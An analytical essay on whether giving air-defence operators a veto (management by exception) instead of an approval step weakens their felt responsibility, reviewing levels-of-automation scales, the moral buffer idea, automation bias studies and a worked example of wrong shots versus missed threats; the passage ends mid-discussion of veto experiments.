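# Approving and vetoing: levels of automation, management by exception and the moral buffer in weapon control

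## The claim that a veto weakens responsibility

Many air-defence weapons divide the decision to fire between a computer and a person. Radar detects an object, and the computer forms a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position and heading. Software then classifies the track as friendly or hostile and works out a response. Under management by consent, also called human in the loop, the machine proposes a shot and fires only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, or human on the loop, the machine fires unless the operator stops it. Engineers rank both arrangements on scales of automation, the best known of which has ten levels. The veto arrangement ranks higher because it gives the machine more of the decision.

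Suppose the software at two identical consoles mislabels a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. One operator must press a button to fire, while the other has ten seconds to press a button to prevent firing. Both accept the label, and both weapons destroy the aircraft. The operators had the same information and made the same mistake, but only the first pressed a button.

The claim is that an operator who allows an attack by not vetoing it will feel less responsible for the deaths than one who approves it, and will check the track less carefully beforehand. If that is right, changing from approval to veto speeds up the weapon but also weakens a restraint that the human operator is there to provide.

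### The moral buffer

The claim draws on the idea of a moral buffer, which comes from research on missile interfaces. *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces* (Cummings, 2003) used the case of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a missile that a controller can retarget in flight with a mouse click. In 2006 Mary Cummings, who then taught aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the idea at length in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. She describes a moral buffer as a form of distancing that an interface can create and that lets people separate themselves morally from what they do. She counts procedures and automated recommendations as possible buffers, as well as screens.

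She relates the buffer to the psychologist Albert Bandura's concept of moral disengagement, but distinguishes the two. Bandura (2002) argues in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that people ordinarily hold back from cruelty because they expect to condemn themselves for it. Moral disengagement removes that restraint without changing the person's standards. People may justify the harm by a worthy cause, give it a sanitised name, play down its effects or blame the victims. They may also obscure their own part in it by displacing responsibility onto an authority or diffusing it through a group until nobody feels responsible.

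Cummings treats disengagement as something a person does, and a buffer as an artefact or process that can enable it. This distinction is less sharp than she suggests, because Bandura (2017), in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, finds much of the disengagement in drone warfare in chains of command, not only in individual minds. The idea of displacing responsibility also needs some adjustment before it applies to a computer. In the obedience experiments that Bandura draws on, an authority tells people that he takes responsibility for the consequences. A computer cannot do this, so Cummings has to assume that users come to see it as a legitimate authority anyway.

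She writes only that "the possibility exists" that an interface creates a buffer. She ran no experiment and measured no operator's sense of responsibility. Her argument rests on other people's findings, many of which concern distance. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, and 35 per cent refused when the victim was in a remote location.

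Distance cannot explain a difference between the two operators, however, because their identical consoles are equally far from the aircraft. The effect of distance is also disputed. Bandura reports that nearly half of drone operators experience high levels of stress. The US Air Force blamed workload, but he thinks the close-up view of the people they kill is the likelier cause. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with operators of robot swarms, argues more generally that distance and mediation can increase moral weight. The experience of drone crews may transfer poorly to air-defence operators, who typically watch symbols rather than bodies, but no one can assume that distance numbs an operator.

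Cummings's discussion of agency bears more directly on vetoes. She quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who warned that users may feel that the machine is in complete control, "disclaiming personal accountability for any error". She also cites work by Nadine Sarter and David Woods on systems that act with little human intervention and give little feedback. People tend to treat such systems as independent agents, and airline pilots ask "What is it doing?" about their flight computers. In a small interview study by Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett, 29 male computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors.

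Cummings's clearest example comes from medicine. APACHE is a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation, but Cummings fears that overworked staff could come to treat its output as the decision, and that a doctor might then say the computer had turned off the life support. This example is management by consent, because nothing happens until a member of staff acts, yet the buffer still forms. Anyone who claims that a veto strengthens the buffer therefore has to show that the buffer is stronger under a veto than under consent, not just that people sometimes hide behind computers.

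Cummings makes no such comparison. She mentions management by exception once in her 2006 paper, when discussing the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, where operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. She lists this alongside confusing displays and poor training, and says that deeper issues of responsibility underlie these problems. Her *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) comes a little closer to the comparison, because it concerns weapons that need a human only when their goal has to change.

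### Four things that "responsibility" can mean

Arguments about the two operators easily go wrong because the word "responsible" has at least four meanings. Changing the default may affect responsibility in one of these senses but not the others.

Causal contribution is the difference a person's conduct made to the outcome. The operator who approved the shot made a difference because the missile would not have launched without the button press. The operator who stayed silent also made a difference, as long as a veto was really available. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists reasons why it may not be. People on the loop may misunderstand the system, be unable to monitor every relevant step, or be too slow. If no human could have judged the track in ten seconds, the operator's silence contributed almost nothing.

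A person is morally responsible for an outcome when blame or praise for it would be appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most analyses share: a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences; and freedom to act otherwise. An operator who had no means of discovering that the track was false has an excuse under the knowledge condition, whether the system required approval or allowed a veto.

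Assigned accountability determines who must answer to a court, an inquiry or a commander. An army can assign it as it likes, and may name the same officer in both modes. If it names an operator who had no real power over the result, that operator becomes a scapegoat.

The claim about vetoes concerns felt accountability, the operator's own sense of having to answer for what happened. This can be weaker or stronger than the accountability others assign. Bandura describes the ideal functionary of a cruel regime as someone with a strong sense of duty to superiors and no sense of answering for the harm. Some operators, by contrast, feel guilty for years after an inquiry has cleared them.

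Researchers usually measure felt accountability by asking people how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The software left each participant six, four, two or one selectable action, and everyone could also reject all the actions on offer. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the system's and its developer's on seven-point scales. Those with one selectable action felt less responsible than everyone else, but the researchers found no significant difference between those with two, four and six.

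### Automation bias is a different failure

Automation bias is a separate possible explanation for why an operator lets a false track through. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or heeding contrary evidence. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong cue, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

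Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when people never consult the contrary evidence and strong when they know of it and follow the machine anyway. They describe two explanations in the literature. People may use the cue as a shortcut to save mental effort, or they may trust the machine's abilities too much. Neither explanation requires people to feel less responsible. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may believe throughout that he is fully responsible for the aircraft. An operator may also distrust the software and still let it fire, thinking that the army is responsible for whatever happens.

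Experimenters can measure people's errors separately from their sense of responsibility. The psychologist Linda Skitka gave half of 80 students a monitoring aid during a simulated flight task, and told them that it was fallible and that the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid issued a directive that the other instruments contradicted. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, records that the students followed an average of 3.92 of these six directives, even though they estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82 per cent when it was 94. Skitka counted these errors from the students' behaviour, and used a questionnaire to ask whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility".

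Researchers studying real weapons cannot tell from an engagement log whether an operator who didn't veto a shot felt little responsibility or merely believed what was on the screen.

### The claim in four premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument can stand as follows.

1. Under a veto default, the operator's usual contribution to a shot is silence.
2. People feel less responsible for what they let happen than for what they do.
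3. People credit the machine with the decision.
4. Weaker felt accountability reduces scrutiny before lethal force.

Premise 3 is largely Cummings's own. So is the outline of premise 4, since she suggested in 2003 that a diminished sense of responsibility could let people decide faster and without proper consideration. The first two premises extend her argument, as does the conclusion that a veto creates a stronger buffer than an approval.

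Whether silence is the operator's usual contribution (premise 1) depends on how crews run the weapon. Records showing that the weapon fires most shots without human input would support the premise. Evidence that operators regularly intervene, by reclassifying tracks or holding fire, or that they put the weapon into automatic mode themselves, would count against it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a version of the last objection, arguing that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon made a choice without which nothing would have happened, and could foresee that the weapon might err. On that view, the veto operator's contribution began with switching the weapon on. The objection is weaker against someone who takes over a console already running in automatic mode.

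Testing the comparison between letting and doing (premise 2) would require an experiment much like the opening example, with the same track, information and time, and only the default changed. Lower ratings of responsibility among the veto group would support the premise, and equal or higher ratings would count against it. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm that is allowed less severely than equal harm that is done, is only indirect evidence, because judging someone's conduct differs from that person's own feeling of having to answer for it. In the drone study by Faas and colleagues, participants with one selectable action felt least responsible. Their role was close to management by consent, since they could accept or refuse the machine's proposal. If pressing "approve" already feels like a formality, a veto default may have little felt accountability left to remove.

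Crediting the machine (premise 3) supports the claim only if people do it more under a veto than under approval. Work by Sarter and Woods gives some reason to expect this, because high authority and sparse feedback together make a system look like an agent. A weapon that fires by default has high authority and, in many designs, gives sparse feedback. Evidence for the claim would need to show both that operators assign more responsibility to the machine under a veto and that they assign less to themselves, because people can blame the machine more without blaming themselves less. The results of Faas and colleagues are unclear on whether judgements about the machine change. In their abstract, they report that these judgements did not differ between conditions, but in their results section they report a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six.

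The evidence for the step from feeling to conduct (premise 4) is the most direct so far, but it is mixed. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference to how airline pilots performed in simulated flights. Pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to err. This finding came from a post hoc analysis, and it may be only that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Cummings cites, did find fewer errors of both kinds when participants had to justify their performance. That supports the premise, but the experimenters again varied assigned accountability, so any effect on feeling is an inference.

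Premise 4 would be weakened if operators felt fully answerable and still failed to veto false tracks, whether from haste, workload or trust in the display. Bandura cites related evidence from an older experiment, in which even a high sense of personal responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm they inflicted. Timing also matters, because questionnaires measure how responsible people felt after the crash, while scrutiny depends on how answerable they feel when the track is still on the screen. A proper test would have to measure both felt responsibility and scrutiny within the veto window, the seconds between the machine announcing an action and the last moment a human can stop it.

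## The scales of automation and where approval becomes veto

The scale that engineers use to rank approval and veto comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a person and a computer could together control a remote vehicle that searches the seabed and recovers objects. They listed ten ways to divide the work, ranging from the human doing everything to the computer doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) published a shorter version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and later writers usually reproduce that one. The table below paraphrases the shorter version and adds a right-hand column for the default action, which is what the system does if the operator does nothing.

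| Level | What the computer does | Default action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the human makes every decision and takes every action | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
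| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the human | The computer acts |

Level 5 is management by consent, and level 6 is management by exception. Over the first five levels, the computer does more and more of the work of finding and narrowing options, but a missile stays on its launcher until a person acts. From level 6 up, the missile launches if the person does nothing, and this is the only point on the scale where the result of doing nothing changes. Levels 7 to 9 differ in how much the person learns afterwards.

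The change from approval to veto matters most when the operator is distracted, undecided or cut off by a broken data link. Without the operator's input, the weapon holds its fire at level 5 and shoots at level 6. The designer's choice of default therefore determines whether an operator's inaction can let a real missile reach the people the battery protects or let the battery fire on a friendly aircraft.

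The numbers are only ranks, so the step from 5 to 6 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Level 6 also does not specify how long the veto window lasts. If the window is half a second, no human can use it, and the weapon in effect works at level 7. If it is ten minutes, the operator may be able to check the track as carefully as under approval, but the weapon will still fire if the operator does nothing. Because the default and the time available can vary separately, a fair test of the claim has to hold the time constant.

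A weapon can move between levels of automation, so a level describes it only in a particular mode at a particular moment. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory primer for air-defence commanders, include a version of the ten levels and Sheridan's distinction between sharing and trading control. A human and a computer share control when they handle different parts of a task at the same time, and trade it when one hands the task over to the other. By their account, an operator of the Patriot missile system who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode to meet a ballistic missile is trading control to the computer.

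### Four stages, each with its own level

The 2000 paper by Parasuraman and his co-authors also changed what the levels apply to. It divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In air defence, the radar and data links acquire the information, and analysis produces the classified track. The decision is whether to engage and with which launcher, and the last stage is the launch. The ten levels fit the last two stages best, because it is not obvious what "suggest one alternative" would mean for a radar gathering information.

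The level of automation can differ widely between stages, as it did in one of Patriot's predecessors, the AN/TSQ-73 Missile Minder, a US Army computer system for directing air-defence units. According to Hawley and colleagues, it consolidated the large amounts of data on which commanders based their decisions. It also recommended which units should deal with which threats. When an officer read a recommendation and gave the order personally, automation was high at the first stage, about level 4 at the third and low at the fourth. Operators could also let the system generate the commands for the air battle automatically, which raised the level of automation at the last two stages and left the first unchanged.

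"Level 6" is therefore an incomplete description of a weapon. Two batteries that fire unless someone stops them within ten seconds both operate at level 6 for firing, but they may classify targets differently. In the first, software classifies the track as hostile. In the second, an officer checks flight plans, tries the radio and marks the track as hostile by hand, after which the software picks a launcher and starts the countdown. By staying silent, the officer in the second battery lets their own judgement take effect, whereas silence in the first lets the software's judgement take effect. The premise that a veto operator usually contributes only silence thus holds only for the first battery.

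Approval systems vary in the same way. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight simulation in which, under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and the paper recommends, for performance reasons, that pilots keep control of the final release. This arrangement combines a high level of automation in the early stages with a low level in the last. The pilot fires the weapon but relies on the computer to identify the target. If the identification is wrong, the pilot may have little more information with which to catch the error than an operator who holds a veto.

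### Sharkey's levels and the three loops

Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted this research to weapons. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a paper for the states discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, sets out five levels of human control and draws on his earlier chapter, *Staying in the loop* (2016). As on Sheridan's scale, human control falls as the number rises. The table pairs Sharkey's levels with the closest of Sheridan's ten and with the labels common in military writing.

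| Sharkey's level | Closest of the ten levels | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A human deliberates about the target before starting an attack | 1 | In the loop |
| 2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | 2 and 3 | In the loop |
| 3. A program selects the target and a human must approve | 4 and 5 | In the loop |
| 4. A program selects the target and a human has limited time to veto | 6 | On the loop |
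| 5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement | 7 to 10 | Out of the loop |

The two scales match least closely at level 1. Sheridan and Verplank require only that the human does all the work, whereas Sharkey also requires the human to think about it, with enough time and a full picture of the target area. Hawley and his co-authors write that gun crews once followed a rule to fire at whatever threatened them or the assets in their area. A crew that followed this rule without further thought would be at level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but would not meet the requirements of Sharkey's level 1.

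Sharkey draws his main line between choosing a target from a list and approving a single target selected by the machine, rather than between approval and veto. He rejects both single-target approval and the veto because he expects automation bias to affect both. He also argues that an attack that goes ahead unless a human intervenes undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians. A longer veto window would not answer this objection, because the attack would still be the default.

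The loop labels are convenient but less precise than either scale. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, warns that being in the loop could mean as little as pressing a button to start an attack, or even programming a weapon for a mission. "On the loop" leaves unclear when the human can intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt Sharkey's scheme slightly. At their fourth level, the program selects and engages targets under a human supervisor who can override its choices and abort the attack. Their wording omits the limited time for a veto before the attack, so it would also cover a supervisor who steps in after the first shots. Sheridan's list would put that supervisor at level 7, provided that the weapon reports what it is doing quickly enough. With a gun that fires in bursts, such a supervisor can intervene only after the first burst, in time to prevent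 the second.

The same label can also cover systems with very different stakes. The design consultancy Teague, in *How automation and AI can help warfighters in high-stress situations*, describes the difference between in and on the loop as opting in versus opting out. Its example of opting out is an aircraft that starts defensive manoeuvres and countermeasures against an incoming missile unless the pilot overrides them. An air-defence battery that shoots down an aircraft unless its operator objects has the same default. If the pilot fails to override a false alarm, the aircraft may only make an unnecessary manoeuvre, but the battery may kill an aircrew if its operator makes the same mistake.

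### Where "management by exception" comes from

In *Shop Management* (1903), the American engineer Frederick Taylor described an "exception principle", under which managers should leave routine matters to subordinates and spend their own time on unusual results, good or bad. Later business writers called this management by exception. Charles Billings, an aviation safety specialist at the US space agency NASA, helped apply the idea to flying aircraft. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he placed management by consent and management by exception partway along a range from flying an aircraft by hand to leaving it to the automation. His broader aim was human-centred automation, which he defined as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives" (quoted in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future*, 1997).

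Air traffic control then took up the term "management by exception", with a somewhat different meaning. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied proposals to let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths, which would make the controller a manager of exceptions. To study what the job would demand, they briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the rules of the future system. Under such rules, the controller has to decide when something has become an exception, because the aircraft fly without first giving the controller a list of actions to veto one by one.

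In Taylor's factory, management by exception relies on subordinates and their reports to bring exceptions to the manager's attention. Software that has mislabelled a friendly aircraft as a missile gives no such notice, because it has classified the shot as routine. The operator has to discover the exception without help, within the veto window, from a display that the same software produces. The operator also has much less reason to take silence as a sign that all is well than a manager with a competent subordinate does, since a correct classification and a high-confidence error can look the same on the screen.

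Psychologists who study leadership use "management by exception" in yet another sense. In Bernard Bass's work from the 1980s onwards, it is a style in which leaders deal with subordinates mainly by correcting them. Active leaders of this kind watch for errors, and passive ones wait until a problem reaches them. A leader who insists on approving every order could still manage in this style, so studies of how the style affects staff are not evidence about vetoes over machines.

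### The case against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. The board had reviewed military studies of the subject and found them of little help to designers. It objected that levels focus attention on the computer, when what matters is how the computer and its operator work together, and that they encourage people to think of a vehicle as having one level for an entire mission. It proposed replacing levels with a framework for deciding which functions to delegate, and when, across the phases of a mission and the ranks of the people involved.

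The objection about whole missions is a reason not to assign a weapon a single level of automation, and Patriot's two modes support it. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a weapon needs approval in one mode and fires by default in another. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

Researchers also disagree about whether levels of automation predict how well people perform. David Kaber, a human factors researcher, acknowledged that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he defended the levels as convenient and as the best guidance researchers could offer designers. He hoped that more detailed models would predict better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that 65 years of imprecise predictions point to a faulty concept,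 which more detail will not fix.

Jamieson and Skraaning started from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments. Only four of these included participants who were not students, and in one of the four the military personnel were working outside their own expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning set out the results of those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. They used a rank correlation that is 1 when a measure rises consistently with automation, −1 when it falls consistently and 0 when there is no such trend. For routine performance of the main task, the correlation was 1 in one study, −0.816 in another and 0 in the other three. In the nuclear study, performance showed no trend, but the operators' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased.

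This is a good reason to distrust a designer who promises that moving down a level will make an expert crew perform better, but a weaker reason to believe that levels make no difference. The ranking treats two conditions as tied unless the difference between them is statistically significant, so a small experiment can score 0 because it had too few participants to detect an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves doubt the ranking method, and they accept that levels may yield useful predictions for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. It is hard to say whether a veto is such a task. Running an air battle is complex work for experts, but deciding within ten seconds whether to stop one shot may be closer to a laboratory task than the rest of the job is.

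Jamieson and Skraaning also cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had begun with policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. The airlines abandoned the hierarchy because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single ranking. Jamieson and Skraaning add that at a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Kaber could point to the car industry, where the standards body SAE has adopted levels of driving automation. But Jamieson and Skraaning note that this standard leaves out automatic emergency braking, a familiar case of a machine that acts without waiting for approval.

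### Default actions without a scale

These criticisms don't undermine the comparison between the two consoles, because it never depended on the scale. "The weapon fires unless the operator presses a button within ten seconds" fully states the default action and the veto window without referring to levels. A full description would also include who classified the track and whether the operator chose the mode. The driving standard has gaps, but it is a precedent for this kind of plain description. Smith (2017) points out that its drafters avoided the general term "control", which an engineer may take to mean a feedback loop and a lawyer a grant of authority. Instead, they specified what the driver and the automated system each do.

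The scales of automation do not measure how responsible anyone is, because engineers built them for function allocation, the problem of deciding which tasks to give to people and which to machines. Hawley and his co-authors trace the field's founding rule, to give each the work it does best, to the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951. By their account, the 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues named five considerations for choosing a level of automation: the automation's reliability, the consequences if it fails, the operator's workload and awareness, the risk of overtrust, and the loss of skill. None of these covers whether the operator will feel responsible for a death.

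Responsibility and workload can also move in opposite directions. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that automation had created more and more jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". These operators keep overall responsibility for the system while the machine does most of the work, so more automation on the ten-level scale does not necessarily mean less accountability.

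Billings linked responsibility to the division of work through authority. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls him arguing that air traffic controllers would ultimately be held responsible, and that "you cannot hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority". By that standard, the difference between level 5 and level 6 matters little if a battery's operator can stop a shot but cannot question the classification behind it. At both levels the operator has authority over the firing but not over the analysis, where a friendly aircraft can be misclassified as hostile.

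## What approval and veto each demand of the operator

An operator who does the job properly does almost the same work under approval as under veto. Suppose a battery's software marks a track as a hostile missile, picks a launcher and sounds an alert with ten seconds to go. The operator has to notice the alert, stop any other task and select the track. They then have to look for evidence other than the label, such as whether the object's speed and height fit a missile or whether an airliner is due in that part of the sky, and decide whether the label is right.

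The modes are the same up to this point, but now the approving operator has to press a button if the label looks right, while the veto operator has to press one if it looks wrong. The table shows how one track is handled in each mode.

| What the operator does | Result under approval | Result under veto |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the alert | Weapon holds fire | Weapon fires |
| Is still checking when time runs out | Weapon holds fire | Weapon fires |
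| Checks the track and accepts the label | Weapon fires | Weapon fires |
| Checks the track and rejects the label in time | Weapon holds fire | Weapon holds fire |
| Skips the check and follows habit | Weapon fires, if the habit is to approve | Weapon fires, if the habit is to wait |

The conscientious operator in the second row, who noticed the alert but ran out of time, gets the same result as the one who missed it. Under approval, an operator who is unsure can withhold a shot without resolving the doubt. Under veto, the operator has ten seconds to become confident enough in that doubt to press a button that may leave their own side undefended.

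### A hundred tracks

Suppose the software recommends firing at 100 tracks, of which 90 are real threats and 10 are mistakes. The operator examines 60 per cent of the tracks, recognises half of the mistakes among them, and never rejects a real threat. If mistakes are equally common among examined and unexamined tracks, the operator examines 6 of the 10 mistakes and recognises 3.

Under veto, the operator stops those 3 shots. The weapon fires at the other 97 tracks, 7 of them wrongly, and misses no threats. Under approval, if the operator leaves the 40 unexamined tracks unapproved, the weapon fires only 3 wrong shots but leaves 36 real threats unengaged. If the operator approves them by reflex, the result is the same as under veto.

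| Mode and habit | Wrong shots | Missed threats | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Approval, unexamined tracks left unapproved | 3 | 36 | 57 |
| Approval, unexamined tracks approved by reflex | 7 | 0 | 97 |

The strict version of approval protects friendly aircraft but misses more real threats than veto does. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *e* the share that the operator examines. For every 100 tracks, strict approval avoids 100 × *w* × (1 − *e*) wrong shots compared with veto, which is 4 in the example. It also misses 100 × (1 − *w*) × (1 − *e*) real threats, which is 36. The ratio is (1 − *w*)/*w*, or nine missed threats for each wrong shot avoided, and it does not depend on the share the operator examines. If the software were wrong half the time, strict approval would miss one threat for each wrong shot avoided. A commander choosing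 between the modes therefore needs to know how often the software errs when it recommends a shot, and how much harm a missed threat would do.

The trade-off between approval and veto changes if operators can tell which tracks need a closer look. If all 10 mistakes look odd and fall among the 60 tracks that the operator examines, the operator recognises 5 of them in either mode. Strict approval then misses 40 real threats without preventing any more wrong shots than veto does. An operator with time to examine all 100 tracks would make 5 wrong shots and miss no threats in either mode, because the default affects only the tracks that nobody examines.

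Comparing the reflex approver with the veto operator is the right way to test the moral claim. Both check the same 60 tracks, overlook the same mistakes and shoot down the same seven friendly aircraft, but the approver presses the button 97 times and the veto operator presses it 3 times. If the approver feels more answerable for those seven aircraft, neither the results nor the amount of checking can explain the difference.

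In the example, the number of wrong shots would change if the default affected checking. If a weaker sense of responsibility led the veto operator to examine 40 per cent of tracks instead of 60, wrong shots would rise from 7 to 8. If having a veto made the operator more watchful and the share rose to 80 per cent, wrong shots would fall to 6.

The example supports premise 1, that the veto operator's usual contribution to a shot is silence, only in a narrow sense. The operator presses nothing for any of the 97 shots, but in 57 cases the operator has examined the track and chosen to let the weapon fire. In the other 40, the operator has made no such decision.

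### Why tracks go unexamined

The 60 per cent figure is made up, but few operators would examine everything. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, but John Hawley has raised the same problem about Patriot crews. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching. An alarm helps an operator notice a proposed shot, but it doesn't help with a mislabelled aircraft, because in that case the alarm itself is wrong. Bainbridge also asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working properly, and doubted that an operator who had seen it work well for a long time would do so.

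Requiring approval makes the operator do something for every track, though this may not keep them attentive. Bainbridge notes that plant managers traditionally made operators log instrument readings for that purpose, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A required button press could become just as routine, turning strict approval into reflex approval.

Even an operator who checks the computer's decisions may be unable to judge them. Bainbridge points out that a computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Yet engineers often install the computer because they think human judgement is inadequate for those decisions, which leaves the operator with what she calls "an impossible task". She recommends that the computer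 use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even where that is less efficient. In air defence, a slower pace would take up some of the time available for interception.

Operators also need to understand the situation before the alert sounds. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once without that background has minimal information to act on. The quality of a veto therefore depends partly on what the operator was doing in the minutes before the veto window opened, and a designer cannot change that by adding a few seconds to the countdown.

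Automation in airline cockpits has shifted pilots from controlling the aircraft towards monitoring it. Wesley Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review written for the US Air Force, reports that pilots of automated aircraft made fewer incorrect control actions but more often failed to step in when they should have. He attributes this partly to pilots checking particular indications to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect, rather than scanning all their instruments. They therefore tend to miss anything else the automation does. On some aircraft, for instance, entering a new landing runway makes the flight computer delete the altitude limits already programmed for the descent, and pilots who don't expect the deletion often don't look for it.

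Operators can also miss an error even when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was full of similar-looking numbers. In the worked example, the equivalent is an operator who examines the track but does not recognise the mistake.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) separates the two kinds of failure more carefully. It reviews experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something failed, a computer aid offered a diagnosis, which participants could verify by calling up other readings. The aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, which 21 per cent of participants followed in one experiment and 75 per cent in another. Most of those who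 followed it had not checked all the necessary readings, and people who had never seen the aid fail checked less.

Manzey and colleagues found in experiments that some people looked at the contradictory readings and dismissed them, while others looked without taking them in. Training operators on an aid that sometimes fails may get them to examine more tracks, but some will still dismiss or miss contradictory evidence.

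### How consent breaks down

Olson and the psychologist Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as the reason. They were more willing to accept management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2 per cent said that automation had surprised them. Many also found overriding it too easy, too difficult, or both at different times.

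Pilots' preference for approval doesn't show that they use it well. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The pilots worked under management by consent, which is supposed to guarantee a human decision. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or correct what the machine proposed. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the machine go ahead.

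*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two kinds of conflict that the pilots faced. A goal conflict lies in the instruction itself, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. An implementation conflict arises when the instruction is sound but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot did not expect. In the 2001 experiment, pilots were particularly bad at spotting implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

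Both kinds of conflict have counterparts in air defence. A proposal to fire at an aircraft in a protected corridor would be a goal conflict, because the shot should not happen at all. If an operator approved one shot and the weapon then engaged a second track, that would be an implementation conflict. Approving the first shot would protect the operator against the second only if the display made clear what the approval covered.

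Olson and Sarter trace the errors to poor feedback from the machine and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A pilot could therefore have thought about a proposal and still missed the conflict, so the experiment does not show that the pilots approved by reflex. Excessive trust in machines does not fully explain the results either. Olson's (1999) dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, associates poor detection with high trust in air traffic control, but also with low trust in the automated systems, so telling operators to be more suspicious of their equipment might not help them find its mistakes.

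### Does a veto make people check less?

The findings on consent show that approval is fallible, but not whether a veto is worse. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and others (2002) that compared the two arrangements, or something close to them, for managing faults in a simulated process. One computer aid diagnosed each fault and recommended what to do. A second did the same, then carried out the actions itself unless the operator vetoed them. The people with the veto spent more time cross-checking the diagnoses and coped better when the automation later failed completely.

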